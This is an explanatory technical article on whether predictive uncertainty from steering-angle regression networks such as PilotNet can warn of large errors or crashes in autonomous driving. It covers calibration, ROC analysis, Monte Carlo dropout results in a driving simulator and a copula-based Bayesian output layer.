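# Predictive uncertainty from neural-network regression as a warning of large errors in autonomous driving

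## Steering networks, predictive densities and what a useful warning requires

An end-to-end driving network is a single neural network that takes camera images and returns a driving command, in the simplest case one steering angle. It replaces older systems in which separate modules find the lane markings, recognise other vehicles, plan a path and control the wheels. Most of these networks are regression models, which predict a continuous quantity, and they return one number per image without estimating how wrong it might be. The output therefore has the same form for a snow-covered track absent from the training data as for a motorway bend that is common in it.

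Some researchers have therefore built networks that return a probability density over steering angles, called a predictive density. The wider the density, the further the right angle may be from the prediction, according to the network. If the density widens when the prediction is badly wrong, the car can alert its driver, slow down or stop. Hoffmann and Klein, in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, propose using the density to trigger a switch to manual control and to find overconfident networks, whose wrong predictions have low variance. Experiments are needed to show whether the density widens at the right moments, and "reliable uncertainty" covers several properties that need separate tests.

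### From a camera image to a steering angle

The best-known network of this kind is PilotNet, which NVIDIA engineers began building in 2015. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the first version. While a person drove, three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road and a computer recorded the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. The team stored the steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. This value does not depend on the car's geometry, and it passes smoothly through zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite. Later work often uses the steering angle in degrees, and everything below holds for either measure.

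Each image passes through nine layers. The first normalises the pixel values, five convolutional layers slide small filters over the image to extract features such as the edge of the road, and three fully connected layers turn those features into one number, the steering command. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. During training, a program compares the network's command with the driver's and adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference. On the road, the network uses only the centre camera and produces 30 commands a second.

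The training images matter as much as the layers. The team kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane and discarded lane changes and turns. A network that learns only from well-centred driving cannot correct its own drift, so the team added shifted and rotated views of the road, each with a command that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds.

On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, this first version steered for about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Nothing in its output marked the other 2%. Failures were much rarer by mid-2020, when *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions. At 100 km/h that is one takeover every five hours, so a useful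 warning has to pick out a few seconds of trouble from five hours of driving.

### Why squared error produces an average

Write *x* for the image, *y* for the driver's steering angle and *f(x)* for the network's output. For any given image, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(f(x)-y)^2 \mid x] = (f(x)-E[y \mid x])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)$$

The network can influence only the first part, which vanishes when *f(x)* equals the conditional mean, the average angle that drivers choose for that image. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived this result for a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data, and noted that the average of several correct values need not be correct. After training, the second part remains as a single number, the average squared error. A conventional network therefore does provide a basic estimate of uncertainty, a Gaussian curve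 centred on each prediction with the same width for every image.

Suppose a box stands in the middle of the lane. Half the drivers in the training data pass it by steering 10 degrees to the left (−10) and half by steering 10 degrees to the right (+10). The conditional mean is 0, which minimizes the expected squared error but aims the car at the box. An output of 0 has a squared error of 100 every time, while either safe angle has an error of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, averaging 200. An uneven split does not help much, since with 70% of drivers going right the mean is still only 4 degrees to the right.

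*RoCUS* (2020) gives the same example for a simulated robot with a laser range sensor. Averaging left and right leads to a head-on collision, so the network instead chooses among 100 ranges of heading. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes the same problem in regression networks that predict a whole path rather than a single steering angle, because the average of two valid paths may run between them. According to *CARIL* (2025), regression was still the dominant choice in end-to-end imitation learning, where a network copies recorded driving.

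Error is also harder to measure when two steering choices are valid. LeCun, Muller and colleagues, in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, trained a network to steer a 50 cm robot truck and sorted its angles into left, straight and right. The network's category differed from the human driver's on 35.8% of the test frames. They attributed part of the disagreement to obstacles that the truck could have passed on either side, where the comparison counted a good decision as a mistake. Any study that defines a high-error prediction by its distance from one recorded angle has the same problem.

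The later PilotNet removed some of the ambiguity by producing separate paths for seven manoeuvres, including the left and right branches of a fork, and leaving a navigation system to choose among them. This works when the route determines the choice, but the route does not determine on which side to pass a box.

### A density in place of a single number

The simplest distributional output layer replaces the one output with two, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together define a Gaussian density over steering angles. Training then maximises the density that the network assigns to the angles drivers actually chose, or equivalently minimises its negative logarithm. Without a constant that plays no part in training, the loss for one image is

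$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The second term penalizes errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. The first term penalizes large variance. Take a prediction that is 4 degrees off. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the first term is 0 and the second is 16/2, so the loss is 8.0. With a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the first term is about 1.39 and the second is 16/32, so the loss is about 1.89. The same error therefore produces less than a quarter of the loss when the network has predicted that an error of that size is likely. When the prediction is exactly right, the narrow density has the lower loss, 0 compared with 1.39 for the wide one.

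The loss on a group of images that the network cannot tell apart is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error on that group. The network therefore learns its variance from its own errors on the training images, without anyone labelling images as difficult.

In front of the box, such a network would ideally return a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. This would rightly raise a flag, meaning a warning issued when an uncertainty score passes a set threshold, but the density would peak at 0, an angle no driver chose. Mixture density networks, Bishop's own proposal, add several Gaussians together and can place a peak at each safe angle. The predictive variance stays about the same, however, because two sharp peaks at −10 and +10 degrees have a variance of about 100, as does the single broad Gaussian. If the car follows one of the two peaks, it is safe, and a flag based on variance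 is a false alarm.

### Ambiguous roads and unfamiliar roads

The box is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that remains however much training data there is. More recordings of people driving around boxes would still show some going left and some going right. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, and more suitable data would reduce it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on highway images that then receives a picture of a dirt track. The network will still return a steering angle, but ideally it would also return a high uncertainty, because the dirt track is an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those in the training set.

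Comparing the outputs of several networks that all fit the training data can provide estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The total variance is the average of their predicted variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their predicted means (the epistemic part). If three networks predict −3, 0 and +3 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 6 and the total is 7. The networks can be trained separately, as an ensemble, or dropout sampling can imitate an ensemble by switching off random units of a single network during prediction.

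A Gaussian output layer on its own can estimate only aleatoric uncertainty. Its loss shapes σ(x) on the training images, but nothing constrains σ(x) on a dirt track absent from those images, so it may be small there. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of training data. If the PilotNet team had kept frames of drivers swerving around obstacles, the choice between steering left and right would have appeared in the data as aleatoric spread. Without those frames, an obstacle in the lane is unfamiliar, and training on lane keeping gives the network no basis for predicting a larger variance.

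### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A predictive density implies how often the steering angle should fall within a given range, which can be checked against recorded driving. Let *F̂ᵢ* be the predictive cumulative distribution function for image *i*, which gives the predicted probability that the angle is at or below any chosen value. Let *Fᵢ* be the true cumulative distribution function and *yᵢ* the angle the driver chose. Hoffmann and Klein use two notions of calibration from the statistical literature on forecasting.

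Probabilistic calibration compares stated quantiles with outcomes. The model's p-quantile, *F̂ᵢ⁻¹(p)*, is the angle below which it places a probability of p, and calibration requires that over many images

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\big(\hat F_i^{-1}(p)\big) \rightarrow p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Researchers can't observe the true distributions, so they count how many recorded angles fall below their predicted quantiles. About 10% should fall below the 10% quantiles, about half below the medians, and so on.

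Marginal calibration compares two overall distributions, the average of all the forecasts and the average of what really happens:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat F_i(y) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(y) \quad \text{for every angle } y$$

Here the recorded angles take the place of the right-hand side. Highway steering is nearly always close to straight, and Hoffmann and Klein note that a model without marginal calibration may put too much probability on extreme angles that drivers hardly ever use there.

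Many studies report prediction intervals instead of whole densities. If the interval for image *i* runs from *lᵢ* to *uᵢ*, coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

The symbol **1** counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Intervals with a nominal level of 90% should cover about 90% of outcomes. Much lower coverage means that the model is overconfident. High coverage on its own is cheap, though, since an interval from full left lock to full right lock contains every possible angle. Sharpness is the missing quantity. It describes how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, and a common measure is the mean width of the intervals, with smaller values meaning sharper forecasts:

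$$\text{mean width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - l_i)$$

The choice between these measures can determine whether a model is judged good or bad. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared 13 metrics for regression on 26 datasets and found that they often gave contradictory results for the same predictions. They warn that researchers could therefore pick whichever metric makes a method look best. One of the two metrics they found most dependable takes the mean interval width, scaled by the range of the outcomes, and adds a steep penalty if coverage falls below the nominal level.

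### Testing a flag

A flag has to single out particular images, so it needs a different test from calibration, which concerns averages over many. Researchers first define which predictions count as high-error, usually those that differ from the reference angle by more than a limit such as 5 degrees. This limit is only a proxy for danger. Bojarski and colleagues observed, when they switched later versions of PilotNet from angles to paths, that the path a car takes at a given steering angle also depends on its dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road.

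With the bad cases fixed, two rates describe a flag at any threshold:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{flagged bad cases}}{\text{all bad cases}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{flagged good cases}}{\text{all good cases}}$$

Lowering the threshold can raise the true positive rate and the false positive rate but never lowers either. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as one half. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Michelmore and colleagues drew ROC curves for a simulated car after labelling 200 images by hand as safe or unsafe, according to whether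 the predicted steering angle would keep the car on the road.

An alarm with a respectable AUC can still be unusable, because bad cases are rare. At 30 images a second, five hours of driving produce 540,000 images, and a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 5,400 of them. Spread evenly, they would set off a false alarm every 3.3 seconds. Bunched together, they would add up to three minutes of alarm in five hours, which a driver might well accept. Both patterns have the same false positive rate, so evaluating each image separately cannot show how the warning would feel in a car.

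The AUC also contains no information about time. Lead time is the interval between a flag and the crash or road departure that it warns of. A score that jumps at the moment of the error can have an AUC close to 1 and a lead time close to 0. The lead time needed depends on what has to happen after the flag. In their simulations, Bojarski and colleagues allowed six seconds for a person to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering. At 100 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in that time. A person needs only part of those six seconds to grasp the wheel, and an automatic brake may need less still, but either has to begin before the car leaves the road.

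Predicting crashes also differs from predicting large errors. *CARIL* notes that small inaccuracies accumulate as a car drives and carry it into positions the training data do not cover. Many half-degree errors in the same direction could take a car out of its lane without any single error exceeding a 5-degree limit. A flag that ranks individual errors well may therefore miss a slow drift.

### A calibrated forecast that never warns

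It is tempting to treat good calibration as proof that a flag will work. A simple forecast shows that it is not. Let *G* be the overall distribution of steering angles on some set of roads, and let a model ignore the camera and return *G* for every image. The average of its forecasts is *G*, which is also the overall distribution of outcomes, so marginal calibration holds exactly. Its p-quantile is always the same angle, *G⁻¹(p)*, and by the definition of *G* a share p of all outcomes falls below that angle:

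$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\big(G^{-1}(p)\big) = G\big(G^{-1}(p)\big) = p$$

So the model also has probabilistic calibration, and its 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. But its variance is the same for every image, so every bad case ties with every good case and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Any threshold on the variance flags either all images or none.

The misses can also occur where they are dangerous. Suppose 90% of the images show straight road, where drivers steer within 2 degrees of centre, while 5% show sharp left bends and 5% sharp right bends. The central 90% interval of *G* then runs from about −2 to +2 degrees. It contains every outcome on the straight road and none in the bends, so its coverage is exactly the nominal 90%. Wibbeke and colleagues point out that correct overall coverage does not guarantee correct coverage at each input.

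*Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a network trained to make point predictions by minimising squared error. It learned to issue the same command for any image, nearly straight and slightly to the right, and the car drove in circles.

A useful flag needs a width that varies from image to image and grows where the errors are large. A check on sharpness would expose the constant forecast *G*, whose intervals are as wide as the whole spread of steering, but a sharp forecast can also have a constant width. A good conventional network could put the same narrow Gaussian around each of its predictions. If its errors, pooled over all images, follow that Gaussian, the network has probabilistic calibration and is far sharper than *G*, but its AUC is still 0.5 because its variance is constant.

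Ranking can also succeed without calibration. If every standard deviation that a model reports were divided by ten, the intervals would be far too narrow, but the order of the images, and therefore the AUC, would not change. This is acceptable to an engineer who only needs a threshold, which can be set from test drives, but a car that acts on a stated 1% risk needs calibrated uncertainty.

Evaluators must therefore check three things about any driving network that reports its own uncertainty. The first is whether the uncertainty is calibrated, both on roads like those in the training data and on other roads. The second is whether predictions with large errors receive higher uncertainty scores than the rest, by a wide enough margin to keep the number of false alarms tolerable. The third is whether the warning comes early enough for the driver or the car to prevent harm.

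## Dropout sampling in a driving simulator: does uncertainty rise before a crash?

Michelmore and colleagues (2018) let a network drive a simulated car until it crashed and checked whether the network's uncertainty had risen beforehand. They estimated uncertainty by dropout sampling, which works on any network trained with dropout and needs no new output layer. Their best uncertainty measure, mutual information, ranked dangerous moments above ordinary ones clearly more often than chance would. But at the threshold they chose for predicting crashes, it would also raise about 100 false alarms a minute.

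### Sampling a network with dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, a program sets a random selection of units to zero for each image, so the network cannot learn to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, so the network returns the same angle every time it receives the same image. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass then uses a different random subset of units and returns a slightly different angle.

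In the driving study, the program copied each camera image 128 times and sent the copies through the network as one batch, with a 5% chance of dropping each unit in the dropout layers. It used the mean of the 128 predicted steering angles as the steering command and their spread as the measure of uncertainty. A desktop computer could do this at the simulator's rate of about six frames a second.

Bayesian statistics justifies treating the spread between dropout passes as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian network would hold a probability distribution over all its weights, given the training data, and average its predictions over that distribution. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Dropout uses a much simpler distribution, in which each unit's outgoing weights either keep their learned values or become zero. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training,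 combined with a penalty on large weights, fits this simple distribution to the Bayesian one for a related model, the deep Gaussian process.

They demonstrated the effect on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout switched off predicted an absurd value and gave no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the prediction was still wrong, but the sampled predictions were more spread out than they were near the data. The spread kept growing with distance from the data in networks built from ReLU units, the type used in the driving study, but levelled off in networks with tanh units.

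Later tests of Monte Carlo dropout have been less favourable. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared it with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks on simple regression problems, and found that the spread of its predictions was sometimes smaller away from the training data than close to it. According to a review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly on unfamiliar inputs. The dropout rate controls both the regularisation and the size of the uncertainty, so an engineer who adjusts it to improve the driving also changes the warning.

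Dropout sampling is of little use when the car approaches the box in the middle of the lane. Training with squared error pushes each thinned network towards the average steering angle, so all 128 passes may output the same angle, one that takes the car straight into the box.

### A noise term that swamps the rest

For the regression network, Michelmore and colleagues calculated the predictive variance from *T* = 128 passes with outputs *ŷₜ*:

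$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\right)^2$$

The last two terms together are the variance of the sampled angles. The first, 1/τ, stands for noise in the recorded steering and is the same for every image. The study reports τ = 0.00328, which makes 1/τ about 305.

As a simplified example, four passes on one image might give angles of 1, 2, 2 and 3, with a variance of 0.5, and four passes on another might give −4, 0, 4 and 8, with a variance of 20. The second variance is 40 times the first, but adding the constant raises them to 305.4 and 324.9, which give standard deviations of 17.5 and 18.0. Adding the constant doesn't change how images rank by variance, so the AUC stays the same, and a flag with a suitably adjusted threshold still picks out the same images. But the width of the density now carries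 almost no information about the image.

It is also much too large in any plausible unit. The simulator limits steering to 25 degrees either way. If the variance is in squared degrees, the standard deviation is 17.5 degrees, which is more than the 14.4 degrees for a uniform guess over the whole range. But the unit is probably not degrees, because Towards Data Science's *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity's Driving Simulator* describes the steering labels in the simulator's sample data as already divided by 25, so that they run from −1 to 1. The regression network's root-mean-square error of 0.1107 fits that scale, where it equals about 2.8 degrees. An error of 0.11 degrees would be hard to reconcile with a car that crashed twice a lap. On the scaled range, a standard deviation of 17.5 is nearly nine times the full steering range.

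The noise term is about 25,000 times the network's mean squared error of 0.012. This ratio does not depend on the unit, provided the study used the same one throughout. Prediction intervals built from this density would be wider than the steering range, so their high coverage would be uninformative.

The constant is so large because of how the team obtained τ:

$$\tau = \frac{l^2 p}{2N\lambda}$$

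Here *l* is a length-scale (0.01), which expresses how quickly the modeller expects the output to vary with the input, *p* is the probability of keeping a unit (0.95), *N* is the number of training images and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights (10⁻⁶). If *N* is 80% of the study's 24,496 images, the formula gives about 0.0024, the same order of magnitude as the reported value. None of these quantities measures how far the predicted angles lie from the driver's. In their own regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that gave held-out data the highest likelihood. The same search would have removed most of the excess here, but it would still have given every road the same noise level.

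### Steering as a choice among 200 classes

Both networks in the study were versions of PilotNet, trained on images from the Udacity simulator, a free program for teaching self-driving. Udacity supplied 8,037 of the images, and the team recorded the rest while driving at around 15 mph. The team set aside a random 20% for testing and added a mirror image of each frame with the steering reversed.

The first network predicted a steering angle by regression. The second split the 50-degree steering range into 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide, and predicted a probability for each class. It chose the right class 67% of the time, and many of its mistakes were only a few classes off. It also crashed less often, with an average of zero to one crash per lap compared with two for the regression network, although both steered jerkily.

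Recasting steering as classification makes more measures of uncertainty available, because each of the 128 passes now returns a whole distribution *pₜ* instead of one angle. The entropy *H* of a distribution is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

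$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{200} p_c \log p_c$$

If every pass gives 50% to steering left around a box and 50% to steering right, the average distribution is also 50/50. The entropy of the average and the average entropy of the passes are both 0.69 (in natural logarithms), so the mutual information, which is their difference, is 0. The 50/50 split in each pass reflects the two choices the road offers. If instead half the passes put all their probability on left and the other half put all of theirs on right, the average is still 50/50, but each pass has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. Plain entropy is the same for both images, while mutual information rises only when the passes' predictions differ, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

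However, mutual information ignores how far apart the predicted steering angles are. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, point out that entropy does not change when the same probabilities move to different classes, and the same is true of mutual information. Passes that split between 0 and 0.25 degrees get the same score as passes that split between −10 and +10, though only the second disagreement could put a car off the road. On 23 tabular datasets, measures that account for the order of the classes detected errors better than the standard ones. A variance calculated from the 200 class probabilities would also account for distance, but Michelmore and colleagues tested only mutual information, entropy and the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that do not predict the most common class.

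### Ranking 200 images

The first test used the 200 hand-labelled images, a random sample of the test set. A prediction counted as unsafe if a straight line from the centre of the car, representing roughly three seconds of travel, ended off the road.

The regression variance had an AUC of 0.64, which the team described as only slightly better than guessing. Mutual information reached 0.77, the best of the three classification measures. At a threshold of 0.612, it flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

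These figures are uncertain. Michelmore and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 images were unsafe. If 40 were, a standard approximation gives overlapping 95% intervals of about 0.68 to 0.86 for mutual information and 0.54 to 0.74 for the regression variance. The comparison also changes both the measure and the network. Whether an image counts as unsafe depends on the angle the network predicts for it, so the set of unsafe images may have differed between the two networks.

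The straight line is a crude guide to where the car would go. At 15 mph, the car travels about 20 metres in three seconds, and a line of that length drawn at 10 degrees ends 3.5 metres to the side. A car with a typical wheelbase of 2.7 metres that held its wheels at 10 degrees would follow an arc ending about 11 metres to the side. The car follows neither path, because the network issues a new command six times a second. The team briefly tried a curved line, but the reported labels were based on the straight one and a person's judgement of where the road ends.

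Mutual information might not keep its lead over entropy elsewhere. Khan, Alamdar and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Zero Biased Steering Angles in Self-driving Simulator Datasets*, found that people who steer the Udacity simulator with a keyboard tap the arrow keys a few times in each bend, so most frames of a right turn can have a recorded angle of zero. Such labels would make bends look ambiguous and raise the entropy there, even where the prediction is safe. Mutual information subtracts that ambiguity, so part of its advantage might come from the flawed labels. In grading eye disease from photographs, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found that entropy did better than mutual information under dropout sampling, scoring 0.249 against 0.425 on a measure where lower is better.

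Few of the 200 test images can have been unfamiliar to the network, because a random split of recorded driving puts near-identical neighbouring frames into the training and test sets. The test therefore contained hardly any roads that were missing from the training data, which is where epistemic uncertainty ought to be most useful.

### Before the crash

For the second test, the team let the network drive until it crashed, then checked the uncertainty from one to six seconds earlier. They did the same for moments of normal driving with no crash afterwards, and drew ROC curves for two, three, four and five seconds ahead. Mutual information separated the two groups best at three seconds. With a threshold of 0.501, it flagged 73% of the crash cases and 28% of the others.

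The team chose both the three-second interval and the threshold after seeing these results, and reports no check on a fresh set of crashes, so the true performance is probably somewhat worse. For the first five crashes, the study also lists when mutual information first crossed the threshold and when it reached its clearest peak:

| Crash | First crossing, seconds before | Clearest peak, seconds before |
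|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Four of the five first crossings would leave the six seconds that Bojarski and colleagues allowed for a person to take over and restore normal driving. None of the peaks would leave that long, and a car cannot respond at the peak anyway, because a peak can be identified only after the score has fallen.

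The first crossings are hard to interpret at a 28% false positive rate. If ordinary frames crossed the threshold independently, fewer than one in 100,000 six-second stretches of safe driving would contain no flags. Almost any crash would then follow an "early warning" by chance. Real frames are not independent, so the effect is weaker, but Michelmore and colleagues do not report how far back they searched or how often a similar run of flags occurred without a crash.

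The usefulness of the warning also depends on speed. At 15 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in three seconds, which is more than enough for an automatic brake to stop it. If uncertainty rises because of something the camera can see 20 metres ahead, such as the start of a sharp bend, the same warning at 100 km/h would come 0.7 seconds before the car reached it. The team planned to vary the speed and try real data in later work. Their next study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), still used a simulator, this time CARLA.

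### A hundred false flags a minute

At six frames a second, a minute of driving contains 360 frames. If the normal moments in the crash test were typical of ordinary driving, 28% of those frames would raise a flag:

$$6 \times 60 \times 0.28 \approx 101 \text{ false flags a minute}$$

False flags would come about once every 0.6 seconds. A very generous estimate assumes that the car crashes once a minute and that the 73% detection rate holds for all 36 frames in the six seconds before each crash. Each minute would then have about 26 correct flags and 91 false ones, so more than three in four would be wrong. With one crash an hour, less than half a percent of flags would be correct.

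Single frames are too unreliable to trigger a brake, but a car could combine several, for example by sounding the alarm only when at least four of the six frames in a second are flagged. If frames were independent, this rule would detect 80% of the dangerous seconds and give about three false alarms a minute, compared with 100 false flags a minute from single frames. Longer windows would be more accurate still, but each extra second of waiting would shorten the warning by a second.

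The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that frames are independent. At 15 mph the car moves 1.1 metres between frames, so consecutive images show nearly the same road. Averaging removes random variation in the score between frames, such as variation caused by which units dropout removed, but it can't remove a high score that persists while the car is in a certain kind of place. In the worst case, the false flags would occur in unbroken runs and the alarm would still sound for 17 seconds of every minute.

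Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End-to-End Control*, trained a dropout network on more than seven hours of real driving in a Toyota Prius. The variance between passes was higher in tight turns, which were also rarer in the data. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher where data are scarce, but a car that takes most bends safely may then get repeated false alarms in them, however long the averaging window.

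Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, again used the Udacity simulator, with networks that could drive several laps without an error. They caused failures by adding rain, fog, snow and darkness, or by using deliberately faulty networks. They took the highest dropout variance in each one-second window, rather than judging single frames, and set the threshold from scores recorded in normal driving. With 32 passes per image, this method detected an average of 92% of the failures one to three seconds ahead. Plain regression variance did much better than one might expect from its AUC of 0.64 in the earlier study, perhaps because unfamiliar weather is a kind of problem that dropout sampling can detect.

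False alarms were still the weakness of dropout sampling, with only 37% of its warnings correct. Ensembles of separately trained networks gave far fewer false alarms. When the number of dropout passes was increased from 32 to 128, 36% of warnings were correct. More passes reduce random variation from sampling, so that variation was probably not the main cause of the false alarms, and averaging over time would have removed few of them.

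## A Bayesian output layer that reproduces the observed distribution of steering angles

Dropout sampling passes each image through the network dozens of times, and it doesn't tie the spread of the resulting predictions to how people steer. Hoffmann and Klein tested an output layer that needs only one pass per image. They kept PilotNet up to its last hidden layer and added a Bayesian regression on top, built so that the predictive densities, averaged over many images, should match the overall distribution of steering angles in the training data.

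Klein, Nott and Smith proposed the underlying model in 2021. Hoffmann and Klein, who call it the implicit copula neural linear model, contributed a way to fit it to hundreds of thousands of driving images in hours instead of days.

### From steering angles to normal scores

The method begins with *F*, the overall distribution of recorded steering angles, where *F(y)* is the share of angles at or below *y*. Hoffmann and Klein estimate it by kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian curve on every recorded angle and averages the curves. Their recordings come from California highways, where most angles lie within 15 degrees of straight ahead. They limited the angles to 50 degrees in either direction because larger ones belong to manoeuvres such as U-turns and parking.

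Each angle then becomes a normal score:

$$z = \Phi^{-1}(F(y))$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *F(y)* turns the angle into a percentile, and Φ⁻¹ finds the value at the same percentile of the bell curve. The median angle becomes 0, the 84th percentile about 1 and the 98th about 2. The scores follow the bell curve however lopsided or sharply peaked the distribution of angles is.

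The stretching is considerable. A car that always drives straight has an error equal to the recorded angle, and Hoffmann and Klein report how often that error stays below several limits on their validation images. If left and right are equally common, those figures imply the following scores for steering to the right:

| Steering angle | Share of images within this angle of straight | Percentile | Normal score |
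|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 33.1% | 66.5 | 0.43 |
| 1° | 52.1% | 76.1 | 0.71 |
| 2° | 65.1% | 82.6 | 0.94 |
| 5° | 93.2% | 96.6 | 1.83 |

The half degree next to straight ahead takes up 0.43 units, while the three degrees from 2 to 5 take up only 0.89.

Hoffmann and Klein then train PilotNet to predict *z* instead of the angle, again by minimising squared error. Training on *z* puts relatively less weight on large errors in bends, which are the errors it is most important to warn about. For example, predicting 2 degrees when the driver steered 5 has 36 times the squared error of predicting 0 when the driver steered 0.5, but the ratio is only about 4 when the errors are measured in normal scores.

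### A regression on ten features

PilotNet's last hidden layer has 10 outputs, and the ordinary network multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up to get its prediction. In a neural linear model, the engineer keeps these outputs as features and replaces the fixed weights with a Bayesian linear regression. Write *ψ(x)* for the 10 features of image *x* and β for the 10 weights. The regression is

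$$\tilde z = \psi(x)^\top \beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 1), \qquad \beta \sim N(0, P^{-1})$$

The term ε is random noise. The last expression is the prior, the distribution the modeller gives the weights before looking at the data. In the versions used here, *P*⁻¹ is a table with the prior variance of each weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bayesian inference combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior, an updated distribution over the weights.

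Most neural linear models apply such a regression directly to the quantity of interest, with simple priors. According to Hoffmann and Klein, the resulting densities have a single peak and are too simple for driving. They instead run the regression on normal scores, where a bell curve is a reasonable assumption, and then use a copula to restore the shape of *F*.

### How a copula links one image to another

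A copula describes how several quantities depend on each other, leaving aside how each one behaves alone. Smith (2021), in *Implicit Copulas*, explains the idea through Sklar's theorem of 1959, which splits any joint distribution into two ingredients. One is the set of marginals, the distributions of the individual quantities. The other is the copula *C*, the joint distribution of their percentiles:

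$$F(y_1, \dots, y_n) = C\big(F_1(y_1), \dots, F_n(y_n)\big)$$

For the heights and weights of a group of adults, the marginals are the distribution of height in centimetres and the distribution of weight in kilograms. The copula describes how the two are related by percentile, such as the tendency of people at a high percentile of height to be at a high percentile of weight. Recording the heights in inches would not change the copula.

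A modeller can also use Sklar's theorem to build a distribution. The modeller starts with a joint distribution whose dependence is easy to handle, such as a Gaussian, and converts each quantity to its percentile. The joint distribution of these percentiles is the copula implicit in the original distribution, and the modeller can combine it with any marginals. Smith describes such an implicit copula model as using Sklar's theorem twice, to extract the copula and to build the new distribution. Converting to percentiles removes every mean and variance, so a Gaussian copula keeps only the correlations. The regression above has no intercept and can have a noise variance of 1 because neither would affect the copula.

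Copulas usually connect different quantities, but here the copula connects the steering angles of all the training images. Every angle has the same marginal distribution *F*, whatever its image shows. The image still matters for predicting the angle, because images with similar features have strongly correlated angles. What drivers did in one place is therefore evidence about what they would do in a similar one.

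Klein and Smith (2019), in *Implicit Copulas from Bayesian Regularized Regression Smoothers*, derived the correlations. If the weights vary according to their prior, *z̃* has a variance of 1 + *ψ*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*ψ*, which differs from image to image. Every normal score should have a variance of 1, so they multiply by a scaling factor *s*:

$$z_i = s_i \tilde z_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \psi(x_i)^\top P^{-1} \psi(x_i)}}$$

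The correlation between the scores of images *i* and *j* is then

$$r_{ij} = s_i\, s_j\, \psi(x_i)^\top P^{-1} \psi(x_j)$$

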